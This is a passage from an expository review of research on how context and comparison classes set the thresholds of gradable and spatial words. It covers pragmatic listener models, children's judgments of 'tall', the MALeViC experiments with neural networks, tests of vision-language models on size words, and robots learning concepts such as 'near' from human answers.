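"cold", winter in mind: 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.40

"cold", year in mind: 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.50

"Warm" therefore means "warm for winter" with a probability of 0.24 / 0.41, or 59 percent. "Cold" means "cold for the year" with a probability of 0.50 / 0.90, or 56 percent.

A 10 °C day is unusually warm for winter but average for the year, so a speaker has more reason to mention the temperature when thinking of winter than when thinking of the whole year. The reverse is true at 0 °C, which is ordinary for winter but unusually cold for the year.

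The listener learns about the temperature at the same time. "Warm" rules out 0 °C and raises the probability of 20 °C from 10 percent to 36 percent.

Neither preference between the comparison classes is strong. Raising α from 1 to 2 increases them only to 64 and 59 percent. A machine that acted on the likelier comparison would still be wrong more than a third of the time, so when a mistake would be serious, it might do better to ask which comparison the speaker meant.

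The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. A computer-checked proof establishes it for basketball players and jockeys in a version of Tessler and Goodman's model with eleven possible heights. "Tall" said of a basketball player suggests tall for a person, while "short" suggests short for a basketball player. For a jockey, "short" suggests short for a person and "tall" suggests tall for a jockey. The proof also confirms that the choice of class makes no difference when the narrow and broad classes have the same distribution. For example, if winter temperatures were the same as those in the rest of the year, "warm" and "cold" would give the listener no clue about which comparison the speaker meant.

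### A listener who ignores the speaker's reasons

Tessler and Goodman also considered whether a listener needs to think about the speaker at all. Their alternative is a literal listener who looks for the temperature, threshold and comparison class that would make the words true:

L₀(x, θ, c | u, k) ∝ P(c | k) · P(θ) · P(x | c) · δ(u, x, θ)

With the numbers above, "warm" is true of a winter day with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25, and of a day from the whole year with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. This listener therefore takes "warm" to mean warm for the year, with 67 percent probability. For "cold", the two figures are 0.75 and 0.5, so the listener takes it to mean cold for winter, with 60 percent probability. The pragmatic listener reaches the opposite conclusion for both words.

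The answers reverse because this listener uses P(x | c) to describe both the days the speaker has in mind and the day outside. Whenever the listener considers the year as the comparison class, they leave out the fact that it is winter. They are in effect comparing the probability of a warm day in winter with the probability of one in the year as a whole, which is much higher.

Some listeners can work out the likely comparison without considering the speaker's reasons. In the climate imagined earlier, a day is warm for winter above 5 °C and warm for the year above 16 °C. A listener who knows these thresholds and knows it is winter can consider only how often each meaning would be true. About 31 percent of winter days are above 5 °C and fewer than one in a thousand are above 16 °C, so "warm" almost certainly means warm for winter. If "cold" means more than half a standard deviation below the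 mean, 31 percent of winter days are cold for winter and 89 percent are cold for the year, so "cold" probably means cold for the year.

That listener gets both words right, but only because someone supplied a threshold for each comparison class, whereas the pragmatic listener needs only the distributions. Reasoning about the speaker therefore matters most when no one has already set the thresholds.

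### What people thought the speaker meant

In 2017, Tessler and Goodman, with Michael Lopez-Brau, tested an earlier version of the model on 262 people. In one question, Tanya, who lives in Maryland, steps outside in winter and tells a friend, "It's warm." Participants chose whether she meant warm relative to other days in winter or to other days of the year. Other questions covered height, price, weight and the length of videos.

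As the model predicted, people chose the winter comparison more often for "warm" than for "cold", and in summer the difference was reversed. They also preferred the narrower class overall. The model predicts this too, because temperatures vary less within a season than across a year, so "warm for winter" indicates the temperature more precisely than "warm for the year".

The model accounted for 96.5 percent of the variation between the 30 items. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers estimated the distributions of heights, prices and so on from the participants' answers instead of measuring them. They fitted an average and a spread for each of 15 narrow categories, plus four other numbers. The model therefore had 34 adjustable numbers to fit 60 average answers, half of which came from a second experiment about explicit comparisons.

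Choosing between two paraphrases may also have led people to comparisons they would not have thought of themselves. In the 2022 experiment, Tessler and Goodman let people write their own paraphrases. They recruited 837 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 750 who passed comprehension and memory checks. The questions used 90 sets of three categories, such as soup, salad and ice cream, or summer, fall and winter. In each set, one category was near the top of the scale, one near the bottom and one in between. Pairing every category with each of two opposite adjectives gave 90 × 3 × 2 = 540 items.

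In a typical question, John sees a basketball player and Mary says, "They're tall." Participants then completed the sentence "They're tall relative to other ___". In pilot tests without the word "other", many people compared the player with one individual, such as a short friend.

About 60 percent of the 26,317 usable answers named the narrow category, such as basketball players. People named it more often when the adjective went against expectations, as with a short basketball player or a tall gymnast, than when it matched them. The effect was about equally strong at both ends of the scale and close to zero for categories in the middle, such as soccer players. These results fit the pragmatic listener and contradict the literal listener that the researchers had proposed.

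The researchers also noticed that some of their "middle" categories were not in the middle. People considered elephants slow for animals, for example, and treated them more like sloths than cheetahs. They were more likely to take "fast" to mean fast for an elephant than to take "slow" to mean slow for an elephant.

The scoring was fairly crude, because any answer that left out the narrow category counted as a broader class, even if it made a different kind of comparison. For instance, some people took expensive chicken at a butcher's to be expensive relative to other butcher shops, not other meats. But the main pattern held when the researchers dropped the 15 percent of answers that named neither the narrow category nor the most common broader one.

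### Default comparisons

Reasoning about the speaker explains why opposite adjectives suggest different comparisons. People also have habits of comparison that do not depend on the adjective. Participants mostly compared a crow or a seagull with its own kind, whether the adjective was "light" or "dark", but they tended to compare a particular meat with meat in general.

Tessler and Goodman represented these habits with P(c | k), the probability of each comparison class before the speaker says anything. They compared four versions of the model that differed only in this term:

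| Assumption about comparison classes | Variation between items explained |
|---|---|
| Narrow and broad classes equally likely | 14 percent |
| Classes with more common names more likely | 22 percent |
| Basic-level categories favoured | 71 percent |
| Both preferences | 77 percent |

The researchers again estimated the distributions. Another 375 people answered questions such as whether a day in winter is cold relative to other days of the year, and the model was fitted to both sets of answers at once. Every version explained at least 98 percent of the variation in this second set, so all four estimated reasonably well which things are tall, cold or loud. They differed in how well they predicted the comparisons.

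All four versions contain the same reasoning about the speaker, and the table shows only how much each habit adds to it. It does not show that people's answers were 14 percent reasoning and the rest habit. The habits also can't produce the main result of the experiment, because they are identical for "tall" and "short". They determine how likely each comparison is to begin with, and the adjective then changes those likelihoods. Much of the variation among the 540 items seems to have come from differences in the initial likelihoods.

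The basic-level preference was mainly a reluctance to use very broad classes. In the fitted model, basic-level categories such as dogs and narrower ones such as Great Danes were about equally likely, while broader ones such as animals were much less likely. The frequency of a category's name helped explain smaller differences. People usually compared trucks with other trucks but were readier to compare a sedan with vehicles in general, and "truck" is a more common word than "sedan". Frequency alone was not much use. The version of the model that used only frequency explained more of the comparisons than the version with no preference, but it performed worse when the researchers scored both sets of answers together.

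Even the best version left almost a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of its errors look hard to fix with a general rule. It predicted that "weak" and "strong" would suggest different comparisons for teenagers and adults, but participants didn't distinguish between them. Participants compared pencils with other pencils, but pens mostly with other colours.

The reasoning fits into three equations. Knowledge of default comparisons is harder to build into a machine because it has to come from data on how people group and name things.

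### Measured scales

Estimating the distributions from judgments was practical because few people could say how many decibels a diesel engine produces, but an estimated scale can absorb errors in the model. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, collected the distributions separately. They showed 97 people sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights, and asked which was the most likely, without using any adjective. They then put these answers into Lassiter and Goodman's model of the uncertain threshold.

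The model explained 78 percent of the variation in which picture people picked after reading a description such as "It is tall", but only 60 percent of the variation in whether people judged the description true of each picture. Xiang and colleagues conclude that such models are better at predicting what a word communicates than when it is true.

That conclusion applies least to relative adjectives such as "tall", for which the model explained 82 percent of the variation in truth judgments, compared with 69 percent for the choice of picture. It predicted truth judgments least well for adjectives such as "straight" and "empty", whose standard is the maximum of the scale. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding a convention that ties these words to that maximum, so the listener doesn't have to infer their thresholds from scratch.

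They also tested a rival model in which a community settles over time on the thresholds that work best for communication, and speakers and listeners already know roughly where these lie. It did about as well overall, explaining 82 percent of the variation in picture choices and 60 percent in truth judgments. The data therefore do not show whether people work out a threshold during the conversation or mostly know it beforehand.

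### Comparisons outside the taxonomy

The 2022 model chooses between only two classes, one of which contains the other. Real comparisons also depend on what is in view and how the speaker structures the sentence. In *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both with pictures of animals and plants. In one question, participants saw a group of dogs, then a friend beside a Great Dane that was too far away for them to judge its size. The friend called the dog big, and participants completed the sentence "It is big relative to other ___".

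People who read the same sentence compared the dog with dogs in general more often when the group contained several breeds, and with Great Danes more often when the group consisted of Great Danes. The position of the noun had a smaller effect. People compared the dog with Great Danes more often after reading "That's a big Great Dane" than after "That Great Dane is big". Tessler and colleagues explain that in "That Great Dane is big", the noun may be there only to identify the animal. In "That's a big Great Dane", the word "that" already identifies it, so the noun is more likely to specify the comparison. The evidence for the effect of the noun's position is weaker than for the effect of the surrounding dogs, because its range of plausible values nearly included zero.

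Some people still compared the animal with dogs in general after reading "That's a big Great Dane", so a program can't simply take the noun next to the adjective as the comparison class.

In principle, the same pragmatic listener could use all these clues. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a tutorial by Scontras, Tessler and Franke, treats uncertainty about the comparison class as one example of a more general uncertainty about context. But a modeller has to list the possible contexts before the listener can choose among them. In the 2022 free answers, people mentioned comparisons outside the model's list of two, such as items at the same shop, or places instead of times of day.

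The participants in these experiments were also all in the United States. An AI system that used their idea of a winter day would misinterpret people in Sydney or northern Norway. The equations could stay the same, but the temperatures would have to change, and perhaps the default comparisons too.

### Whose comparison counts

Tessler and Goodman's listener tries to work out the comparison the speaker had in mind. *Metasemantics without semantic intentions* argues instead that a salient comparison class fixes the standard for words such as "tall" and "rich", whatever the speaker was thinking of. The two accounts usually give the same result, because speakers usually have the salient class in mind.

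The comparison a speaker intends can differ from the salient one, for example when a visitor from Siberia says "it's warm" in Maryland in January while thinking of January at home. If the speaker's intention determines the comparison, the visitor has said that the day is warm for a Siberian winter. If salience determines it, and the local winter is the salient class, the visitor has said that the day is warm for a Maryland winter, which may be false. Either way, a machine that controls the heating in the visitor's room must account for the Siberian comparison, since it affects what the visitor will find comfortable.

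### Built-in structure or learning from text

The model also gives every gradable adjective the same form of meaning, a comparison between a degree and a threshold. A system with this template built in needs to learn only which scale a new adjective uses, and can infer the rest from the context. Tessler and Goodman left open whether a language model could learn this shared structure from text alone. The RSA calculation becomes impractical across many adjectives and phrases such as "somewhat strong", so *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (2023) examined the related question of whether a language model could estimate people's thresholds for "strong" directly.

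## Teaching neural networks "big" and "small" from pictures

A neural network that learns from labelled pictures starts without the general meaning of gradable adjectives that Tessler and Goodman built into their model. A square labelled "big" in one picture may be smaller than a square labelled "small" in another, so the network has to learn to take the surrounding shapes into account. Children can do this with "tall" by the age of four.

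### Tall pimwits

Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, tested 80 four-year-olds with objects they had never seen before. The basic set was nine pink cylinders with faces, from 1 to 9 inches tall, which the experimenter called "pimwits". Each child put the tall pimwits in a red circle in one trial and the short ones in another. Since the name was new, no child could have learned from listening to adults which pimwits were tall.

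In the basic set, the shortest pimwit that a child called tall measured 7.19 inches on average. When the researchers added four short pimwits, this cutoff fell to 5.44 inches. Adding four tall ones instead raised it to 8.44 inches.

The researchers then replaced the four short additions with silver objects with black dots, called "tulvers". The cutoff was 6.89 inches, close to the original, so the children mostly left the tulvers out of the comparison. Another group saw the same silver objects but heard the experimenter call them pimwits, and the cutoff fell to 5.69 inches. A shared name was enough for the children to put objects that looked quite different into one comparison class.

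Children were less sure of "short". Of the 80, 21 did not call the shortest object short, and some insisted it was "small" or "little". They did better with comparatives. The researchers recorded answers from 79 children, and all 79 correctly picked the taller or shorter of two pimwits.

### Rules for setting the threshold

These results show that the threshold changes with the set, but they don't show how people calculate it. *How Tall Is Tall?* (Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues, 2009) compared nine possible rules with the judgments of 181 adults, each of whom picked the tall pimwits from one set. The table gives the error for seven of these rules. A rule's error is the average gap between the probability it assigns to an item being tall and the share of people who called that item tall.

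| An item is tall if it is | Average error |
|---|---|
| far enough above the mean, in standard deviations | 0.094 |
| near enough to the top of the range of heights | 0.098 |
| in the tallest cluster of items | 0.098 |
| among the tallest items, up to a fixed percentage | 0.124 |
| among the tallest items, up to a fixed number | 0.181 |
| above the biggest gap in heights | 0.251 |
| above a fixed height | 0.283 |

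The top three were too close to separate, so the researchers showed another 107 adults sets with distinct clumps of heights. The standard-deviation rule classed a middle clump as definitely tall when people were unsure about it. The range rule and the clustering rule both did well, and the data did not favour either. The range rule is the simpler one:

T = Max − k × (Max − Min)

Here T is the threshold, Max and Min are the greatest and smallest heights in the set, and k is the share of the range that counts as tall. The best value of k was 0.29.

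The range rule fits the four-year-olds less well. The next table shows the thresholds it gives for Barner and Snedeker's sets, and those from the standard-deviation rule at its best overall setting, 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. The children's figures should lie slightly above the true threshold, because they are the heights of actual pimwits.

| Inches | Basic set | Four short pimwits added | Four tall pimwits added |
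|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cutoff | 7.19 | 5.44 | 8.44 |
| Range rule | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Standard-deviation rule | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.3 |

Adding short objects hardly extends the range, so the range rule lowers the threshold by less than a fifth of an inch, while the children lowered theirs by 1.75 inches. The standard-deviation rule, which failed with adults, matches the children's judgments better. A single formula used to generate "correct" answers for a machine is therefore an approximation that suits some sets of objects better than others.

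### A dataset with a moving threshold

In *Is the Red Square Big?*, Pezzelle and Fernández (2019) used the range rule to label MALeViC, four datasets for teaching networks "big" and "small". Earlier datasets for visual reasoning had treated size as a fixed property, like colour. Mars is small for a planet but larger than any moon, and under that approach it would be labelled small in both comparisons.

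Each dataset contains 20,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with a sentence that is either true or false. A scene shows five to nine coloured circles, squares, rectangles and triangles on a black background. The shapes have ten possible areas, which the researchers numbered from 30 to 120. No sentence is about a shape of the smallest or largest size, so a shape of any size that the sentences do cover can be big in one scene and small in another. Anything that is not big counts as small.

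Suppose a scene contains four squares with areas of 40, 50, 70 and 80, and two circles with areas of 100 and 120. If the sentence is about big squares, only the squares matter:

T = 80 − 0.29 × (80 − 40) = 68.4

The squares of 70 and 80 are big squares. If the sentence is about big objects, the circles count too:

T = 120 − 0.29 × (120 − 40) = 96.8

Now only the circles are big. Adding a square of 110 would raise the threshold for squares to 89.7, so the squares of 70 and 80 would become small even though their sizes stayed the same.

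To imitate disagreement between speakers, Pezzelle and Fernández drew a new k for each scene from a bell curve around 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.066. In the original scene, the square of 70 is big whenever k is above 0.25, which happens about 73 percent of the time. The square of 80 is always big. Because k varies, even a network that applied the rule perfectly with k fixed at 0.29 would get only about 97 percent of the answers right.

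The researchers trained three kinds of network on 16,000 examples per task. The baseline joins a summary of the picture to a summary of the sentence. Stacked attention uses the sentence to decide which parts of the picture to weight most, in two rounds. FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, uses the sentence to adjust the picture's features at four stages of processing. The table shows each network's accuracy on new scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

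| Task | Baseline | Stacked attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Biggest" or "smallest", one type of shape | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| "Big" or "small", one type of shape | 55 | 93 | 85 |
| "Big" or "small" among all shapes in view | 55 | 94 | 93 |
| "Big" or "small" among shapes of the same type | 55 | 78 | 88 |

FiLM's 85 percent is an average over unstable training runs, and the best run reached 94 percent on the validation data. The last task is most like the one the children did, because the noun determines which objects to compare.

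### Shortcuts

A network that found the right shapes could score 92 percent on the last task while wrongly treating "big" as "biggest" and "small" as "smallest", since a small group often has only one big member. Pezzelle and Fernández therefore built harder tests that never ask about the largest or smallest object in the comparison class.

When the comparison class was the whole scene, stacked attention and FiLM still got about 87 percent right. The best possible score with k fixed at 0.29 also fell, to about 92 percent, because more of the questions were about borderline cases. Both networks had learned something close to the threshold rule.

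When the comparison class included only shapes of the same type, stacked attention fell from 78 percent to 48 percent, slightly below chance. Its earlier score must have come from a shortcut, though the researchers could not fully identify it. FiLM fell to 65 percent, and its mistakes clustered near the threshold, as one would expect of a network that had learned the rule imprecisely.

### "Big" with a different noun

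The researchers also tested whether the networks could combine adjectives and nouns in pairs that did not appear in training. They trained new copies on sentences about big circles, big rectangles, small squares and small triangles, then tested them on small circles, small rectangles, big squares and big triangles. FiLM got 85 percent right on the combinations from training and 15 percent on the new ones. Stacked attention got 78 percent and 24 percent.

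Scores this far below 50 percent mean that the networks were consistently following a rule that gave wrong answers. In training, every sentence about a circle said "big", so a network could ignore the adjective and answer "true" whenever the circle was above the threshold. The same rule gives the wrong answer for "The red circle is a small circle". A network that ignores the adjective completely should therefore be wrong on the new combinations as often as it was right on the old ones, and FiLM's scores fit this almost exactly.

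Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that the networks failed to form an abstract representation of "big" that they could use with any noun, as four-year-olds can. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the children already knew "tall" from years of conversation, whereas the networks learned both adjectives from data in which the noun always predicted the adjective. Those data did not favour the correct rule over the shortcut of relying on the noun. A fairer test would pair each adjective with many nouns in training and hold back only a few combinations for testing.

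The result still matters for anyone training a machine to follow instructions, because real data contain accidental pairings too. If a warehouse robot's training examples mention only small boxes and big crates, it may score well in testing and then remove the small crates when someone asks it to keep the big boxes and remove the small ones. Testing it on more examples with the same pairings would not reveal the problem.

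### Telling the relation from a cue

Changing one thing at a time in a scene can show which rule a network has learned. Take the square of 70 in the earlier example, and the sentence "The red square is a big square":

- Adding a square of 110 should change the answer from true to false. A network that relies on the red square's own size will not change its answer.
- Adding a circle of 110 should make no difference. A network that compares the square with everything in view may change its answer.
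- Replacing "big" with "small" in the sentence should reverse the answer. A network that relies on the noun will give the same answer as before.

Barner and Snedeker's additions of pimwits and tulvers work like the first two of these changes. Researchers can also change a network's internal calculations. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song (2026) found that vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures, formed an internal marker for the objects that a prompt made relevant. This marker affected the models' answers, which is evidence of a mechanism that could select a comparison class. To test the threshold in a similar way, researchers would have to find where the model represents it, lower it, and check that borderline objects change from "small" to "big" while clear cases stay the same.

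### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the MALeViC tests on current vision-language models, which learn from far more pictures and text than Pezzelle and Fernández's networks did. It is therefore unknown whether these models would still fail with new combinations. Related tests have had mixed results, and most used models well behind the best of late 2026.

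*Multimodal Pragmatic Inference in Vision-Language Transformers* (McGee, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use size words when a listener needs them. If a picture contains a big hammer and a small one, "the hammer" is ambiguous and a speaker should say "the big hammer". OpenAI's GPT-4o used a size adjective in 64 percent of descriptions when the picture contained such a pair and in 26 percent when it did not. It used colour words about equally often in both cases, so it was not just giving longer descriptions. LLaVA, a smaller open model, showed no clear difference, and another called InstructBLIP never used a size word.

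LLaVA and InstructBLIP did better when the researchers measured the probability the models gave each word in a given sentence. After "point to the big", both gave "hammer" a higher probability when the picture showed two hammers of different sizes. But two hammers also made "hammer" more probable when the sentence had no adjective, even though "the hammer" was then ambiguous. The simplest explanation is that the models gave a higher probability to the name of whatever appeared most often in the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a further test with two hammers and two identical corks, "the big hammer" was still more probable than the ambiguous "the big cork".

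The big pictures were always 500 pixels across and the small ones 150, so a model could have chosen the right word from absolute size alone. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model can change its threshold for "big" with context.

Some models have trouble even with comparatives such as "bigger", which need no threshold. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines what models do when a picture conflicts with what the text leads them to expect. Results agreed 94 percent of the time across eight rewordings of the questions, but only 48 to 54 percent of the time when "Which is bigger?" was changed to "Which is smaller?" The researchers suspect that the models were partly matching keywords, so they treat their own results on size with caution.

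A wrong answer about size can also come from poor vision. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 read grids much less accurately when the cells contain plain squares instead of text. On a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and invented cells, the gap was 34 to 54 points. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), a Claude Sonnet model scored 82 out of 100 at detecting size differences in synthetic images, compared with 95 for colour. A MALeViC-style test of these models would need a separate check that they can see which shape is larger.

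Other models are weak at linking the word to what is in the picture. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes CVCL, a model trained on an infant's experience. CVCL was good at distinguishing sizes using images alone, but it matched the word "big" to the correct one of four pictures only 17 percent of the time, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Replacing "big" with "huge" changed its score by 24 points. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the web, scored 30 and 35 percent with "big".

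Words for amounts raise the same problem as "big", since "many" doesn't mean a fixed number. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) asked 203 people to rate how accurately sentences such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs containing 2 to 100 objects. Across the 20,300 ratings they collected, the average for "many" rose gradually with the number of objects, and the average for "few" fell. The probabilities that two LLaVA models assigned to the sentences followed similar trends. For "many", their correlations with the human ratings were 0.43 and 0.52.

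When the researchers asked the same models to rate the sentences from 0 to 100, most answers were near one end of the scale, and the ratings did not follow the probabilities. Another model, Molmo, became less likely to produce "many" as people's ratings of the word rose, but did better on a multiple-choice test of sentences. A developer who asks a model whether "many" fits a scene therefore can't assume the model will use the word the same way when describing the scene.

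## Teaching a robot "near" and "upright" from a person's answers

The networks in the MALeViC experiments trained on 16,000 labelled scenes per task, far more than anyone would label to teach a household robot one word. Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB) is a method for teaching a robot a spatial word with a few hundred answers from one person. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) tested it on nine concepts, including "near" and "upright", using a computer program to simulate the person's answers.

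### From a few hundred answers to 80,000 labels

Bobu and colleagues define a concept as a function from the state of the world to a number between 0 and 1:

φ(s) ∈ [0, 1]

Here s is the state, which includes the position, orientation and shape of each object, and φ(s) is how strongly the concept applies. For "near", a mug touching a can might score 1 and a mug at the other end of the table 0. φ resembles Zadeh's membership function, except that the robot learns the curve from examples instead of a designer drawing it.

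A working robot does not know the exact state. It has a depth camera, which produces a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces of the objects. A network that learns directly from point clouds needs many labels, because it has to work out where the objects are as well as what "near" means. PCB separates these two problems:

1. A simulator shows pairs of objects, and the person answers questions about them.
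2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes, which the simulator knows exactly.
3. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them.
4. A larger network learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes and the small network's labels.

Only the larger network runs on the robot. Its 80,000 training labels come from the small network, which learned the concept only from the person's answers, so the larger network also learns the small one's mistakes.

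### Demonstrations, labels and features

The robot can ask for three kinds of answer. In a demonstration query, it names the objects and the person arranges them to show what the word means or does not mean. In a label query, the robot arranges the objects and the person says yes or no. In a feature query, the robot asks about the concept itself. Bobu and colleagues had it ask whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on absolute or relative position, and whether size matters. These answers allow the small network to ignore some of its inputs, such as the second object when the concept is "upright".

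According to Bobu and colleagues, 100 labels take two minutes and 100 demonstrations take ten. But demonstrations are more informative because the person can supply plenty of positive examples. Random arrangements rarely put one object above another, for example, and for seven of the nine concepts they produced an average of only 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones.

The robot can make label queries more useful by choosing them itself, which is known as active learning. One strategy is to ask about the scene that the small network is least sure of:

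next query = the state s with the smallest |φ(s) − 0.5|

Suppose the robot has learned that a mug 10 cm from a can is near and a mug 50 cm away is not. Its network gives 0.5 at 30 cm, so the robot asks about that distance. If the answer is yes, the threshold must lie between 30 and 50 cm, so it asks about 40 cm next. Each answer halves the range, and five answers narrow it to about 1 cm.

Learning is slower in practice, because most concepts depend on several measurements and the robot chose its queries in batches of 100. The robot also needs some random scenes, in case it has missed a region where the concept applies. No strategy was best for every concept, but mixing random scenes with scenes the robot was unsure about worked best overall. Adding small variations on scenes with the rarer answer helped further, especially when the robot had few labels.

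### Results for the nine concepts

The simulated teacher calculated its answers from these measurements:

| Concept | Measurement | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Distance between the objects | 0.3 m |
| Above | Angle between the vertical and the line joining the objects | 45° |
| Above (second version) | Overlap of the objects when seen from overhead | None |
| Upright | Tilt of the object from the vertical | 45° |
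| Aligned horizontally | Angle between the objects' horizontal axes | 45° |
| Aligned vertically | Angle between the objects' vertical axes | 45° |
| Forward | Angle between the way one object faces and the direction of the other | None |
| Front | Same as "forward" | 45° |
| Top | Angle between one object's own vertical axis and the direction of the other | 45° |

For most concepts, the larger network classified about 80 percent of test scenes correctly after 500 label queries or 200 demonstrations. Guessing would score 50 percent. At the speeds given above, 500 labels take 10 minutes and 200 demonstrations take 20, so labeling is faster even though the robot needs more labels than demonstrations.

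Bobu and colleagues compared PCB with a network that learned directly from point clouds, using the same number of answers. This network did little better than guessing on six of the concepts, but it eventually also reached about 80 percent on "near" and the two versions of "above". These three depend on where the objects are, which is easy to read from a point cloud. The other six also require the network to recognise which way an object is turned, such as where the front of a teapot is. Most of PCB's advantage therefore came from teaching the robot to recognise orientation.

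The researchers also tested whether a robot could use the concepts as goals. They took 1,000 scenes where a concept did not apply and had a computer move one object to wherever the larger network gave the highest score. For most concepts, more than half of the new positions satisfied the true definition. This success rate is well below the accuracy on test scenes, probably because a search for the highest score can end at a position that the network scores incorrectly.

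On a real robot arm, the networks found suitable positions for objects they had not seen in training, but Bobu and colleagues give no success rates. A person who asks for the mug "near the can" takes for granted that it should be upright, but a mug lying on its side can be just as near, so the researchers added a small penalty for unusual orientations.

### What a real teacher would change

A simulated teacher, not a real person, taught the robot all nine concepts. The teacher always applied the same definition of each concept, and its only mistakes were labels the researchers reversed at random. PCB usually still worked when they reversed up to 10 percent of the labels, but did much worse at 25 percent.

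People are more likely to hesitate near the threshold, where a robot using active learning asks the most questions. Suppose a person's threshold for "near" varies between answers, following a bell curve with a mean of 30 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the robot asks about distances spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, about 4 percent of the answers will conflict with a fixed threshold of 30 cm. That share rises to about 32 percent if the robot asks only about distances between 25 and 35 cm.

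These conflicts may do less harm than random errors because they show where the person is unsure. But the experiment did not test such conflicts, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be a poor model of human error. With a real teacher, a score of 0.5 may also reflect a borderline case, which further questions will not settle.

### A fixed distance for a relative word

The simulated teacher never counted objects as near if they were more than 0.3 m apart. This limit is reasonable for mugs and cans on a table, and the experiment used only objects of about that size. But a chair 0.6 m from a door would not count as near it under this rule, although most people would say it is.

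"Near" is relative, like "tall". People judge the mug against other places where it could stand on the table, and the chair against other places where it could stand in the room. A simple way to include this comparison class is to set the threshold as a share of the size of the scene. If the table measures 1.5 m from corner to corner, the room measures 6 m and the share is 0.2, the thresholds are

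table: 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 m

room: 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 m

A mug 0.25 m from the can and a chair 0.6 m from the door are now both near. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), which describes a system for understanding spoken or written commands to robots, scales distances by the size of the scene for this reason. Somebody still has to decide what counts as the scene. If the robot uses the whole room as the scene for the mug, almost everything on the table becomes near the can.

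Other objects matter too. Costello and Kelleher (2006), in *Spatial Prepositions in Context*, asked 12 people to rate sentences such as "the circle is near the triangle" as descriptions of pictures. Adding a third shape lowered the ratings even when it was on the far side of the triangle, and they fell further when it was close to the circle. A simple formula fitted the ratings well:

nearness = −(distance from circle to triangle) + (distance from circle to third shape)

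Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.99, compared with 0.93 for a formula that used only the first distance. Each correlation covered only six positions and used ratings averaged over all participants, so individual judgments would be harder to predict. Hund and Plumert (2007) found a similar effect for "by". Four-year-olds and adults were more likely to say that a block at an intermediate distance was by a landmark when nothing was in between.

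A designer can write rules for some of these effects. In *A Spoken Dialogue System for Spatial Question Answering* (2019), a program that answers questions about toy blocks first calculates a score for "near" without taking the other blocks into account. If block A has an ambiguous score of 0.55 for being near block B, and B is the closest block to A, the program raises the score slightly. Purpose is harder to include. Costello and Kelleher note that "near" means something quite different for a bomb than for other objects of the same size.

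A real teacher would probably use many of these clues without mentioning them, and PCB could learn only some of them. The small network can receive the objects' sizes, so it could learn that "near" extends further for larger objects. Under the 0.3 m definition, however, the correct answer to "does size matter?" is no, so the network doesn't receive the sizes. Neither network receives information about the room or other objects. If a person calls a mug near a can in one scene, but not in another where a bottle stands between them, the network gets two different labels for the same distance. As with "warm for winter" and "warm for the year", it needs the missing input, which here is the bottle, to tell the two cases apart.

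A fixed definition suits "upright" better, because its scale has an end point at exactly vertical. The acceptable tilt still depends on the purpose. An empty mug can lean 20 degrees without much harm, but a full one will spill.

Some systems still use one distance for "near" in every scene, including the one in *SpatialMem* (2026), which answers questions about indoor spaces from video. Its designers exclude test questions where the distance is within 0.15 m of a threshold. This avoids arguments about the correct answer but leaves borderline cases untested. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) recommends inferring distances from ordinary instructions, since the meaning of "near" depends on the shape and function of the object the speaker refers to.

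### Learning one person's features

At two minutes per 100 labels, teaching nine concepts with 500 labels each would take about an hour and a half. Researchers have looked for kinds of answer that contain more information. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person teaches a robot a feature by moving the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. A feature is a measurable property that affects how the robot should behave. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person would start at the laptop and move away. The feature's value should fall at every step, so a movement recorded as 20 states gives the order of 190 pairs of states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that non-experts could teach features to a simulated arm this way.

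Such a movement mainly teaches "nearer", which needs no threshold. By default, the robot assumes that the feature is about 1 at the start and 0 at the end, so the range depends on where the person stops.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, developed a way to teach how context changes a feature. When a stove is off, a robot arm can pass directly over it. When the stove is hot, distance matters. Their method learns a calibrated feature, which takes the ordinary distance and the rest of the state and returns an adjusted value:

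φ′ = f(φ(s), s)

f should give every distance the same value when the stove is cold, but very different values to close and distant positions when it is hot. To teach this, the person compares pairs of states and says which better respects the feature, or that they are equally good. The robot can then reuse the calibrated feature in other tasks.

In simulation, after the same number of training questions, the method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. It did not always learn that distance didn't matter when the stove was off, because random pairs of states covered some situations poorly.

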